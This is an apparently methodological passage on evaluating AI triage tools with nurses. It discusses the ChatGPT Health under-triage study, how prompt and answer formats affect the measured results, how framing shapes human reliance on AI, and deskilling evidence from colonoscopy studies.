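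The wording of the scenarios, instructions or answers is a confounder if it differs between the arms. For example, if the tool needs structured input, the aided nurses might read a tidy summary while the unaided nurses read a rambling account, and part of the difference in their results would be due to the summary. Wording that is the same in both arms doesn't bias the comparison, but it can change the size of the AI's effect, as a time limit can.

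It also matters whether a rewrite changes only the wording or the information as well. Leaving out a patient's oxygen level limits what anyone can know about the case and may change the right answer.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives the public health advice, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then ran each of these 60 vignettes (short written cases) under 16 conditions, which combined four factors: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient passed on a remark such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, and whether the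 patient mentioned an obstacle such as lack of insurance. The AI had to answer with one of four letters:

- A: stay at home
- B: see a doctor within weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer. On these, the AI was right 93% of the time when the answer was B and 77% when it was C, but only 35% when it was A and 48% when it was D, the answer for emergencies. It therefore under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses).

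Those 64 responses came from four vignettes describing only two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The AI under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic patient in 5 of 32. Because the 16 variants of each vignette describe the same emergency, these results are strong evidence that the AI disagreed with the reference answer on this asthma case, but weak evidence of how often it misses emergencies in general. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it under-triaged the patient in none of 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would give an under-triage rate of 17% (33 of 192).

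The other 30 vignettes were borderline, and the physicians who set the reference answers accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Of the four factors, only the remarks had a statistically significant effect. The AI's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline responses with a remark and 3.3% without one. The abstract describes the remarks as friends or family minimising the symptoms, but the methods also mention false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the acceptable range. This is good evidence that such remarks can change the AI's recommendation in borderline cases, but weaker evidence that they make it underestimate urgency.

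Adding test results and other findings had a larger effect, cutting over-triage of patients who could have stayed at home from 95% to 34%. Under-triage of emergencies rose from 47% to 56%, though chance could easily explain that difference. These comparisons change the information as well as the wording. For example, a negative strep test gives the AI a new reason to recommend that a patient with a sore throat stay at home.

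An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reported the company's view that the tool is meant for ongoing conversations in which users add context. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued in the paper that an AI that misses emergencies in a clean clinical description is unlikely to do better with a patient's incomplete one. That is plausible, but they used one standard prompt and did not test whether other wordings gave different results.

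### The same emergencies in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran that test. The original prompt told the AI to use only the information in the message, to pick one letter even if it would normally ask questions first, and to state its confidence. They took the reference variant of each of the 60 vignettes, which had no remark and no obstacle, and gave it to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied whether the case kept its original wording or read like a patient's message, and whether the model answered with a letter or in free text. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rates were:

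| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient-style | 21% | 50% |

Free-text answers raised measured under-triage by about 19 percentage points over letter answers with the original wording, and by about 29 points with the patient-style wording. With letter answers, patient-style wording added only 4 points. Across all 60 vignettes, the answer format mattered much less, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%.

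The free-text answers were less alarming than one would expect from the 50% figure. Every answer counted as under-triage had been scored C. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so advice to be seen today has to be scored as one or the other. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to judge the free-text answers, and told them to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. About 60% of all the free-text answers to patient-style messages included such conditions, and 37% asked the patient a question but got no reply.

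The effect of forcing an AI to answer with a letter depends on the case and the model. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used an asthma case of their own and changed one part of the prompt at a time. Forbidding clarifying questions, restricting the model to the message and capping the length of its answer made little difference, but switching from a letter to free text made a large one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs with a letter and in all 25 with free text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Forcing a letter therefore produced failures in this experiment, although it removed them in the later one.

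The reply tested models through their developer interfaces, not ChatGPT Health itself, whose settings may differ. It also used only the reference variants, so its results should be compared with ChatGPT Health's answers to those same four prompts, one of which was an under-triage, rather than with the 52%. Even that comparison is unreliable, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of the 16 variants of the asthma vignette without test results, and the reference variant was the one exception. Using only the reference variants also excluded the remarks, which can have a large effect. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues separately ran all 16 variants of the diabetic vignette without test results, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 8 of the 8 variants without a remark and 1 of the 8 with one.

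The researchers could read letter answers directly but needed judges to map free text onto the four levels, and the two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style answers. The models also wrote a new response for each format, so the design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. A physician checked 24 difficult answers, 15 of which needed a second look. In all 15, the physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended, but thought the benchmark's reference answer was appropriate in only 6. Some of the measured error is therefore disagreement among doctors. An earlier title of the reply blamed the format and not the models' capability. The current title, which includes the words "not only", claims about as much as the evidence supports.

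The 52% figure is therefore not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but the reply doesn't show that the product is safe.

### From AI alone to nurses with AI

Neither experiment had human users, so neither can show whether a patient would have gone to hospital after reading the advice, or whether a nurse would have noticed that it was wrong.

The answer format could matter differently once a nurse is involved. Advice to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if ketones are high, counts as an error on the four-letter scale, but a nurse with a ketone meter can act on it within a minute. The letter C alone includes no condition for her to check. A relative's reassuring remark might sway both the nurse and the AI, so that they make the same mistake, or she might discount it from experience and overrule the tool. Only an experiment with nurses can show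 which happens.

The AI-only results do show that a score from one format may not apply to another. The evaluator with 40 nurses should therefore measure the tool's performance alone on exactly the text it will receive in the trial, and with the same kind of output that the nurses will see, including any confidence rating. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, asking them to rate each from A to D and state their confidence. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of the available ratings, including all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency, so the confidence ratings would not have warned a nurse about those errors.

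### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

Telling people how accurate a tool is can change how they use it, even when the tool stays the same. In the first of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to diagnose a made-up disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. A simulated AI gave a recommendation with each of 60 images and was wrong on 10, all with 40% dark and 60% light cells. One group had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third had read nothing about its accuracy.

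On the images that the AI got wrong, the students made errors 13% of the time in the "20% wrong" group, 20% in the "80% correct" group and 29% in the group without information. Vicente and Matute conclude that it helps to emphasise errors more than accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was far from significant. The clearest contrast was between "20% wrong" and no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the images that the AI got wrong. The results support telling people something about errors, but they don't establish whether the wording of the percentage matters. Two earlier studies that Vicente and Matute discuss had conflicting findings on this.

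Their next two experiments replaced the percentage with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the second experiment, with 198 people, the warning cut errors on the misleading images from about 30% to 17%. In the third, with 243 people, the error rates were 35% without the warning and 32% with it, while a group that worked without AI made errors on only 4% of the same images. The AI clearly increased errors on those images, and the warning didn't reliably prevent this. Unlike triage, this was a task people could do almost perfectly unaided, so the AI could mislead them much more than it could help.

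An overall error rate also doesn't show which cases the AI gets wrong. The students who had read nothing about accuracy later estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they still followed its wrong advice most often. A triage nurse would probably learn more from being told that a tool tends to underrate asthma than from a percentage.

The first experiment also shows that wordings meant to be equivalent can produce different results. For half of the students, more dark cells meant disease, and for the other half, more light cells did. Students made significantly more errors with one version. Vicente and Matute suspected that people were readier to accept a false alarm than a missed disease, but neither later experiment found a significant effect of the type of error. They had randomly assigned the two versions within each group, so the unexplained difference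 did not confound the comparison between groups.

In a triage trial, the evaluator should describe the tool as a hospital would describe it to its staff. If the aided nurses hear that the tool is 95% accurate, the trial measures the combined effect of the tool and that message, and a hospital that tells its staff something else may get a different result.

### Points gained and points lost

Instructions can also describe the same score as a gain or a loss. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) had 397 people search for the best of 576 combinations of settings on two dials. Each person did two searches alone and then two with a simple AI helper that controlled one of the dials. Half saw scores between 0 and 100 and tried to gain points, while the other half saw scores between −100 and 0 and tried to lose fewer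 points. The researchers also told half of each group the best score available.

People in the loss frame tried 20 fewer settings with the helper than they had alone, and their scores fell significantly. People in the gain frame tried only 6 fewer and scored about the same as before. Gurney and colleagues suggest that some people in the loss frame trusted the helper too much. Knowing the best available score reduced the drop in effort but made no significant difference to the change in scores.

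The solo searches always came first, so the fall in scores may partly reflect boredom or tiredness. The comparison between frames is stronger because the researchers assigned frames at random, but people in the loss frame had worked harder alone and may have been more tired by the time the helper arrived. The finding is a reason to describe scores identically in both arms. It is a weak guide to how loss framing would affect nurses, because turning dials is very different from assessing patients.

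### When researchers can call an error bias

Researchers who run experiments like these often conclude that people relied too much or too little on the AI. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that most of these experiments don't support that conclusion. Under their standard, which comes from decision theory, researchers can blame bias for a participant's worse answer only if a perfectly rational person, given only the information participants received, could have worked out which answer was best.

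To find the best answer, the rational person needs to know the possible answers, how the researchers will score them, and enough about how the visible information relates to the truth. That includes how common each outcome is, unless the display already gives the probability for each case. The person then updates the starting probability using the case and the AI's advice, and picks the answer with the highest expected score. Hullman and colleagues say that researchers should judge participants against this answer rather than against what turned out to be true. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because a reliable forecast predicts rain has not made a mistake if it stays dry.

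A review of 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions found that the standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers.

An instruction that leaves out the cost of under-triage shows why this matters. Suppose a nurse has to choose between "urgent" and "not urgent", and let p be the probability that the patient is urgent. Rating the patient urgent has the lower expected cost when

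p > cost of over-triage / (cost of over-triage + cost of under-triage)

If the instructions tell nurses only to "choose the correct level", two nurses can rationally give different answers for a patient who has a 30% chance of being urgent. A nurse who considers both errors equally bad should answer "urgent" only when the chance is above 50%, and so should answer "not urgent" here. A nurse who considers under-triage nine times as bad as over-triage should use a threshold of 10%, and so should answer "urgent". The answers differ because the instructions don't specify how to weigh the errors.

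Here are invented results for 100 such patients, with each over-triage costing 1 and each under-triage costing 9:

| Rating given to all 100 | Accuracy | Over-triaged | Under-triaged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30% | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Not urgent | 70% | 0 | 30 | 270 |

If the unaided nurses rate these patients urgent, an evaluator who counts correct answers will report a bias towards over-triage. If the AI optimises for accuracy and persuades the aided nurses to choose "not urgent", the trial will show a 40-point gain in accuracy even though the harm from errors nearly quadruples.

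Triage nurses surely know without being told that missing an emergency is the worse error, but they may not know how much worse the evaluator thinks it is. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who relies on such background knowledge is also testing how well participants' beliefs happen to match the researcher's own. As they acknowledge, this doesn't undermine a randomised comparison. If aided nurses score higher than unaided ones in a well-designed trial, the AI caused the difference in scores, however bad the nurses thought each error was. But the evaluator can't also conclude that the unaided nurses decided badly.

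It makes sense to tell the 40 nurses in the instructions how serious each error is, using a hospital's own priorities if it has written them down, and to score the answers with the same weights. This makes the task slightly artificial, because nurses on duty aren't given a table of weights. An evaluator who wants to see how nurses weigh errors by themselves can leave the weights out, but should then describe the nurses' choices without calling them mistakes.

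### The mix of emergencies and AI errors

Nurses learn from the cases how often to expect emergencies. Test sets often contain many emergencies because a realistic sample would include too few to study. If 5% of patients were emergencies, a realistic set of 60 cases for the 40-nurse trial would contain only three. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which compares two AI triage tools for patients, uses 40 vignettes, 42.5% of which belong to the two most urgent levels.

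Enriching the test set with urgent cases can change the right answer for an individual patient. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients are urgent but 40% of the test cases are, and that a mild set of symptoms is half as common among urgent patients as among the others. A patient with those symptoms has about a 5% chance of being urgent in the hospital and a 25% chance in the test. If missing an urgent patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a rational nurse should rate a patient "urgent" when the chance is above 10%. The nurse should therefore rate this patient "not urgent" at work and "urgent" in the experiment.

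A nurse who notices that the test is full of emergencies may start rating more patients as urgent. If nurses in both arms do this, under-triage falls and over-triage rises, which leaves the AI fewer missed emergencies to correct. The arms may also differ, because aided nurses who see the tool flag four patients in ten as urgent could notice the mix, and change their threshold, sooner than unaided nurses.

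The mix also affects the arithmetic. Suppose the AI raises accuracy on urgent cases from 80% to 90% and lowers it on the others from 80% to 75%. Overall accuracy then changes by

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1 point in the test

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points in the hospital

The same tool looks slightly helpful in one place and harmful in the other. If the evaluator reports results for each urgency level separately, readers can redo this calculation for their own hospital, though this won't correct for a shift in the nurses' thresholds. To limit that shift, the evaluator can tell all the nurses what share of the cases is urgent, so that they at least work from the same figure, even if it differs somewhat from the share they see at work.

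Evaluators also need to take care over the share of cases that the AI gets wrong. Those who want to study over-reliance may pick many such cases, but the trial then measures the effect of a worse tool, and nurses who spot the errors will trust it less than they would in practice. Some of the experiments that Hullman and colleagues reviewed gave participants accurate-sounding information that didn't match the task, most often by quoting the AI's accuracy on other test data. If participants also learn the right answer after each case, their experience contradicts what they have read. Vicente and Matute told participants 20% when the true error rate was 16.7%, a small mismatch. They also kept the misleading images out of the first ten so that a bad first impression wouldn't interfere with the effect of the message. A triage evaluator could do the same, or place the AI's errors at random and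 accept that some nurses will meet one early.

### Writing, checking and assigning the versions

The first step in testing whether wording matters is to write matched versions of each case with the same facts, such as a nurse's note and the patient's own account. If the facts have to differ, as when one version leaves out the vital signs, experts should set a new reference answer for that version. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the same reference answer when they removed the test results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues criticise this in the diabetic case, since a patient with known diabetes would normally have a glucose reading to hand.

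Rewriting a scenario can change how urgent it seems. For the reply to the ChatGPT Health test, an AI model wrote the patient-style messages under written rules that forbade adding or removing facts. A physician who had not seen any of the triage results then compared all 60 messages with the originals, and eight had to be replaced. Four had softened the signs of urgency, two had blurred the timing between symptoms and test results, one had a relative telling the story, and one had added a remark about having no lab results. Without this check, the researchers might have attributed the effect of milder cases to the patient's style.

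That check used one physician, who saw both versions side by side and could have overlooked a difference because reading one version affected how they read the other. For the 60 triage cases, a stronger check would divide the versions among at least two experienced nurses from outside the trial, so that no nurse sees both versions of the same case. The nurses would rate the urgency of each case without knowing the purpose of the comparison. If the two versions of a case get different urgency levels, the evaluator rewrites one and has it rated again. Nurses sometimes disagree even about identical text, so different nurses should also rate a few unchanged cases to show how much disagreement is normal.

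The evaluator then randomly assigns the wording of each case. Each nurse can see 30 randomly drawn cases as notes and another 30 in patients' words, with no case repeated. Using the same set of draws in both arms keeps the wording balanced between aided and unaided nurses. The evaluator should assign each nurse a single version of any instructions about the tool's accuracy or the consequences of errors, because a nurse can't forget the first version halfway through.

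The answer form should be identical in both arms. If nurses answer in free text, the people who turn the text into urgency levels shouldn't know which arm it came from. At least two of them should score each answer so the evaluator can report how often they disagree. It is simpler to ask nurses for an urgency level and include an optional box for conditions such as "sooner if the fever returns".

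The evaluator should choose the main version before the trial, normally the one closest to how the hospital will use the tool. The report should give under-triage and over-triage for every version. Suppose the tool cuts under-triage from 20% to 10% when nurses read patients' own words, but only from 12% to 11% when they read notes. The average reduction of 5.5 points matches neither situation, and a hospital where nurses work from notes should expect a reduction of about 1 point.

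## Accounting for prior exposure to the AI system

A nurse who has worked with a triage tool for six months interprets its suggestions differently from a nurse who uses it for the first time in an experiment. The experienced nurse may know which patients it tends to triage incorrectly, or she may have stopped checking its suggestions. The evaluator with 40 nurses has to find out how much experience they already have, decide how much more the study will give them, and account for what they learn while rating the 60 cases.

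### Exposure before and during a study

Some nurses will have used the tool at work, and others a similar tool or a general chatbot. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, whether they had used AI in medical practice in the previous six months, and 32 had. Good experiences can make nurses accept suggestions with less checking, while months of false alarms can make nurses dismiss them. In a randomised trial, prior exposure differs between the arms only by chance, though it can still be an effect modifier. It becomes a confounder when a study compares nurses who chose to adopt a tool with nurses who didn't.

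The training a study provides can also change how much nurses rely on the tool. They may start the trial trusting it too much if it gets every practice case right, or ignoring it if the instructor dwells on its mistakes. Teaching people about AI's weaknesses doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, includes a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy.

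During the study, only the aided arm gains exposure to the AI. This exposure results from having the AI, so it is a mediator, like decision time, and analysts shouldn't adjust for it. But it makes "the effect of the AI" ambiguous, because the tool may help more or less on case 60 than on case 1.

### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi resolve this ambiguity by defining four effects. Let Y_t(a, b) be the nurses' average accuracy on case t, where a is 1 if they had the AI on every earlier case and 0 if they had it on none, and b is 1 if they have the AI on case t and 0 if they don't.

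- The global effect, τ_t = Y_t(1, 1) − Y_t(0, 0), compares always having the AI with never having it.
- The immediate effect, δ_t = Y_t(0, 1) − Y_t(0, 0), is what happens when nurses get the AI for the first time on case t.
- The habituation effect, Δ_t = Y_t(1, 1) − Y_t(0, 1), compares nurses who are used to the AI with nurses getting it for the first time, when both have it on case t.
- The skilling effect, λ_t = Y_t(1, 0) − Y_t(0, 0), compares nurses who have just lost the AI with nurses who never had it.

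Here are invented accuracies for case 41:

| | Without AI on case 41 | With AI on case 41 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI on cases 1–40 | 70% | 78% |
| AI on cases 1–40 | 66% | 75% |

The immediate effect is 78 − 70 = 8 points, the habituation effect is 75 − 78 = −3, and the global effect is 75 − 70 = 5. The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the accuracy of the first-time users cancels out:

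δ_t + Δ_t = [Y_t(0, 1) − Y_t(0, 0)] + [Y_t(1, 1) − Y_t(0, 1)] = Y_t(1, 1) − Y_t(0, 0) = τ_t

The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4 points. A negative value means people have become worse at doing the task without the AI, which researchers call deskilling. A positive value would mean they had learned something from using the AI and retained it.

Deskilling can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose nurses at a hospital use the tool every day, and the hospital tests it by switching it off for randomly chosen patients. Comparing the two cells in the bottom row gives a benefit of 75 − 66 = 9 points. Nurses who had never had the tool would score 70%, so adopting it gained the hospital only 5 points. The other 4 points are the harm done by taking the tool away from nurses who have come to depend on it. The 9-point figure is right for estimating how much an outage would lower scores, but not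 for advising a hospital that has yet to buy the tool.

The four effects also help to separate exposure to the tool from fatigue and practice when the AI's effect changes over a session. Wang and Baiocchi split the change since the first case into two parts:

τ_t − τ_1 = (δ_t − δ_1) + Δ_t

In the example, the AI adds 4 points on the first case and 5 on the 41st for nurses who have it throughout, but 8 on the 41st for nurses who first get it then. The nearly constant effect in the first group therefore combines two opposing changes. The AI's benefit to nurses without experience of it rises by 4 points, perhaps because they are tired, while habituation reduces the benefit by 3 points for nurses who have had it all along.

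Separating these parts requires a group of nurses who start using the AI partway through the experiment, and measuring the skilling effect requires another group who stop using it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design with staggered starts and stops, the stepped double wedge, but it needs many participants. If ten nurses first get the AI on case 41, their accuracy on that case is estimated from only ten decisions, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Pooling the first few cases after the switch would reduce this error but would mix a little habituation into the immediate effect.

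Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed looked for effects of repeated exposure, although every trial had people who used the algorithm more than once. The median number of decisions per person was 28. The count of 51 is slightly rough because the AI research tool Elicit selected the trials and one researcher checked its work, changing its classification of repeated exposure 36 times.

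### Help that fades and harm that disappears

The example above shows one of the two combinations of signs that matter most, a positive immediate effect with a negative habituation effect. The tool helps at first, but the help fades. Whether the tool is still worth having depends on how much the help fades. If the habituation effect were −10 instead of −3, the global effect on case 41 would be −2, and anyone relying on a trial that stopped after a few cases would recommend a tool that later does harm. For this pattern, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing the tool's suggestions only on the cases where people are most likely to benefit.

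In the opposite pattern, harm disappears with practice. Suppose the tool distracts new users and lowers their scores by 4 points, but nurses who have used it for 40 cases score 9 points higher with it than first-time users do. The global effect is then −4 + 9 = 5 points, and a short trial would reject a useful tool. The remedy is to give nurses realistic practice before they use the tool on patients, or to design an interface that is quicker to learn.

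An evaluator can't identify the cause from either pattern alone. The tool can become less helpful over time because nurses come to accept everything it suggests or because they come to ignore it, and these problems call for opposite kinds of training. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing participants afterwards. The evaluator can also count separately how often nurses follow right suggestions and how often they follow wrong ones.

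### Why reliance changes with use

Wang and Baiocchi model three ways reliance might develop. With growing automation bias, people agree with the tool more often as they use it, whether or not it is right. With growing disregard of alerts, each wrong suggestion makes them less likely to follow the next one. With better calibration, they learn to follow right suggestions more often and wrong ones less often.

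Suppose that nurses choose between "urgent" and "not urgent", that the tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that repeated use changes how often they follow it by 10 percentage points:

| Development | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | +10 points | +10 points | 8 − 2 = +6 points |
| Growing disregard of alerts | −10 points | −10 points | −8 + 2 = −6 points |
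| Better calibration | +10 points | −10 points | 8 + 2 = +10 points |

Growing automation bias raises accuracy here because the tool is usually right. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that getting used to the tool had helped the nurses, and would miss that they had become less likely to catch its mistakes. If those mistakes were missed emergencies, the higher accuracy might not be worth it. Real nurses may also accept nearly all the correct suggestions from the start, in which case deferring more would mostly add errors.

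The model of growing disregard assumes that people quickly find out when the tool was wrong. In an emergency department, a triage nurse may learn a patient's outcome hours later, or never. Delayed feedback can also lead people to blame the wrong cause. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 video-game players commanded aircraft in a naval battle with advice from two AI agents, one for attack and one for defence. Each game involved up to seven decisions. After a bad result, players often delayed their attacks in the next game, although the timing of their defence had more influence on the score. A nurse who hears that a patient deteriorated in the waiting room might likewise blame the tool when the cause was a wrongly recorded pulse.

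### First impressions and the order of errors

The order in which people see right and wrong suggestions might matter as well as the number of each. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, the AI's first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. Every reader had the same start, so the experiment can't show whether the early correct suggestions made them trust the AI too much or the wrong advice would have misled them anyway. Testing this would require a second group who saw some of the errors among the first 10 suggestions. The start was also unusually favourable, because randomly shuffling the 12 errors among all 50 mammograms would leave the first 10 free of errors less than 5% of the time.

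Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, made this kind of comparison after two earlier studies had produced conflicting results. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw correct suggestions first relied on the AI too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw errors first underestimated it. Honeycutt and colleagues, however, found that order made no significant difference to trust across several sessions.

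In the first of Pesenti and colleagues' two experiments, 359 people looked at 40 blurred photographs in which a fictitious AI had drawn a box to mark a face, correctly in 60% of cases. They could confirm the box or move it. All the groups saw the same photographs, but the AI's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The groups were almost equally accurate, at 75% or 76%, and trusted the AI almost equally. Their responses differed slightly on difficult photographs where the AI's box was wrong. People's final boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19% on average in the group that saw most of the errors early, and by 24% in each of the other groups. Early errors seem to have made people a little more sceptical when they were unsure.

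The second experiment, with 354 people, varied the AI's accuracy in a first session and then gave everyone the same second session. After first-session accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80%, agreement with the AI in the second session was 63%, 62% and 61%, respectively. The researchers had told participants that the AI had been updated between sessions, which may have led them to disregard their earlier experience with it.

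These results from large groups are reassuring, but they don't rule out stronger effects in triage. Most people can recognise a face, and participants rated the AI at only about 3 out of 7 throughout the first experiment, so they had little trust to lose. A nurse who can't easily check a suggestion has more reason to judge it by the tool's record.

The study by Choudhury and colleagues is closer to triage. Each clinician judged 21 short written cases, each with an AI recommendation, and learnt after every answer whether the recommendation had been right. The first four recommendations were right, the next two were wrong, and 11 of the 21 were wrong overall. Half of the clinicians saw one series of cases and half saw another. In the first series, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over the four right recommendations, fell to 3.6 at the first wrong one and ended at 3.2.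 In the second series, it started at 4.8, fell to 3.5 at the same point and recovered to 4.3 by the end.

The clinicians gave each rating before learning whether the recommendation was right, so the sudden drop isn't evidence that an error had shaken their trust. They had probably noticed that the recommendation looked implausible. The slower trend is a better sign of exposure, and it differed between the series. Adjusted for whether each recommendation was right, trust declined by 0.056 points per case in the first series, or about 1.1 points from start to finish, and did not decline in the second. But the series contained different cases, and only the second had a 45-second limit. More clinicians in the second series also had over ten years of experience (25 of 34, against 13 of 34). Any of these could explain the difference in trends.

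Trust was a poor guide to behaviour. Clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). To measure how exposure changes reliance, evaluators should therefore record what nurses do with each suggestion and treat trust ratings as a supplement.

The order of difficulty can matter too, because a tool that nurses first use on easy cases may seem more reliable than it is. Parakh and Feigh varied whether players played an easy or a hard game earlier, but they pooled both groups in their analysis, and their design can't isolate this effect. The initial version of the study used one order with 16 players, and a later version used the other with 10, so any difference could also come from when people took part. The AI agents also gave worse advice in the easy games, so changing the order of difficulty changed the order of good and bad advice too.

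### Colonoscopy without AI after its introduction

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with 648 from roughly the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 experienced endoscopists worked in both periods. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

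The apparent negative skilling effect could reflect a change over time rather than exposure to the AI. Measuring a skilling effect requires comparing people who have and haven't used the AI at the same point in time, but here all the endoscopists without exposure worked in the autumn and all those with exposure worked in the winter. Every centre used the tool, so there was no control group to show whether the same change would have happened without it.

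Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. Colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the period before AI was introduced to 1,382 in the period after. The additional patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas were found in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but 15% of younger ones. The share of men rose, which should have raised the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or over, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so other differences may remain.

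The researchers also mention regression to the mean. Detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, including a drop of 12 points from 39.7% at one of them. Regression to the mean could explain why rates fell more at these centres than at the others, but it should have raised rates at the weakest centres, and rates fell at all four. A change in patients that affected every centre seems a more serious alternative to deskilling as an explanation.

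In the second period, colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without AI in the same months and 28.4% without AI before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling had lowered the 22.4% figure, and that the same effect may have exaggerated AI's benefit in many randomised trials. Any comparison of aided and unaided results made only after exposure has this problem. But the three percentages would also fit if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. Both figures from that period would then be low for that reason, and the 2.9-point difference between them would be the tool's real benefit.

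Some doctors question whether a fall in unaided detection would be a loss. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may have shifted their attention to tasks the AI doesn't do, such as making sure they inspect the whole bowel. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the tool fails, and they recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. In a published reply, the original researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

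Later evidence is mixed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
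| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling may be temporary. The two studies may not disagree, because the 95% interval for the experienced Norwegians runs from roughly a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise, which doesn't exclude a loss close to the Polish one. The order of the periods was also fixed. For the inexperienced endoscopists, the average gap between colonoscopies before and after AI was about 17 months, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

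Training with AI may even improve some people's skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better. However, the study was retrospective and included only six people, so differences in ability could easily have produced the result.

### The randomised comparison that would settle it

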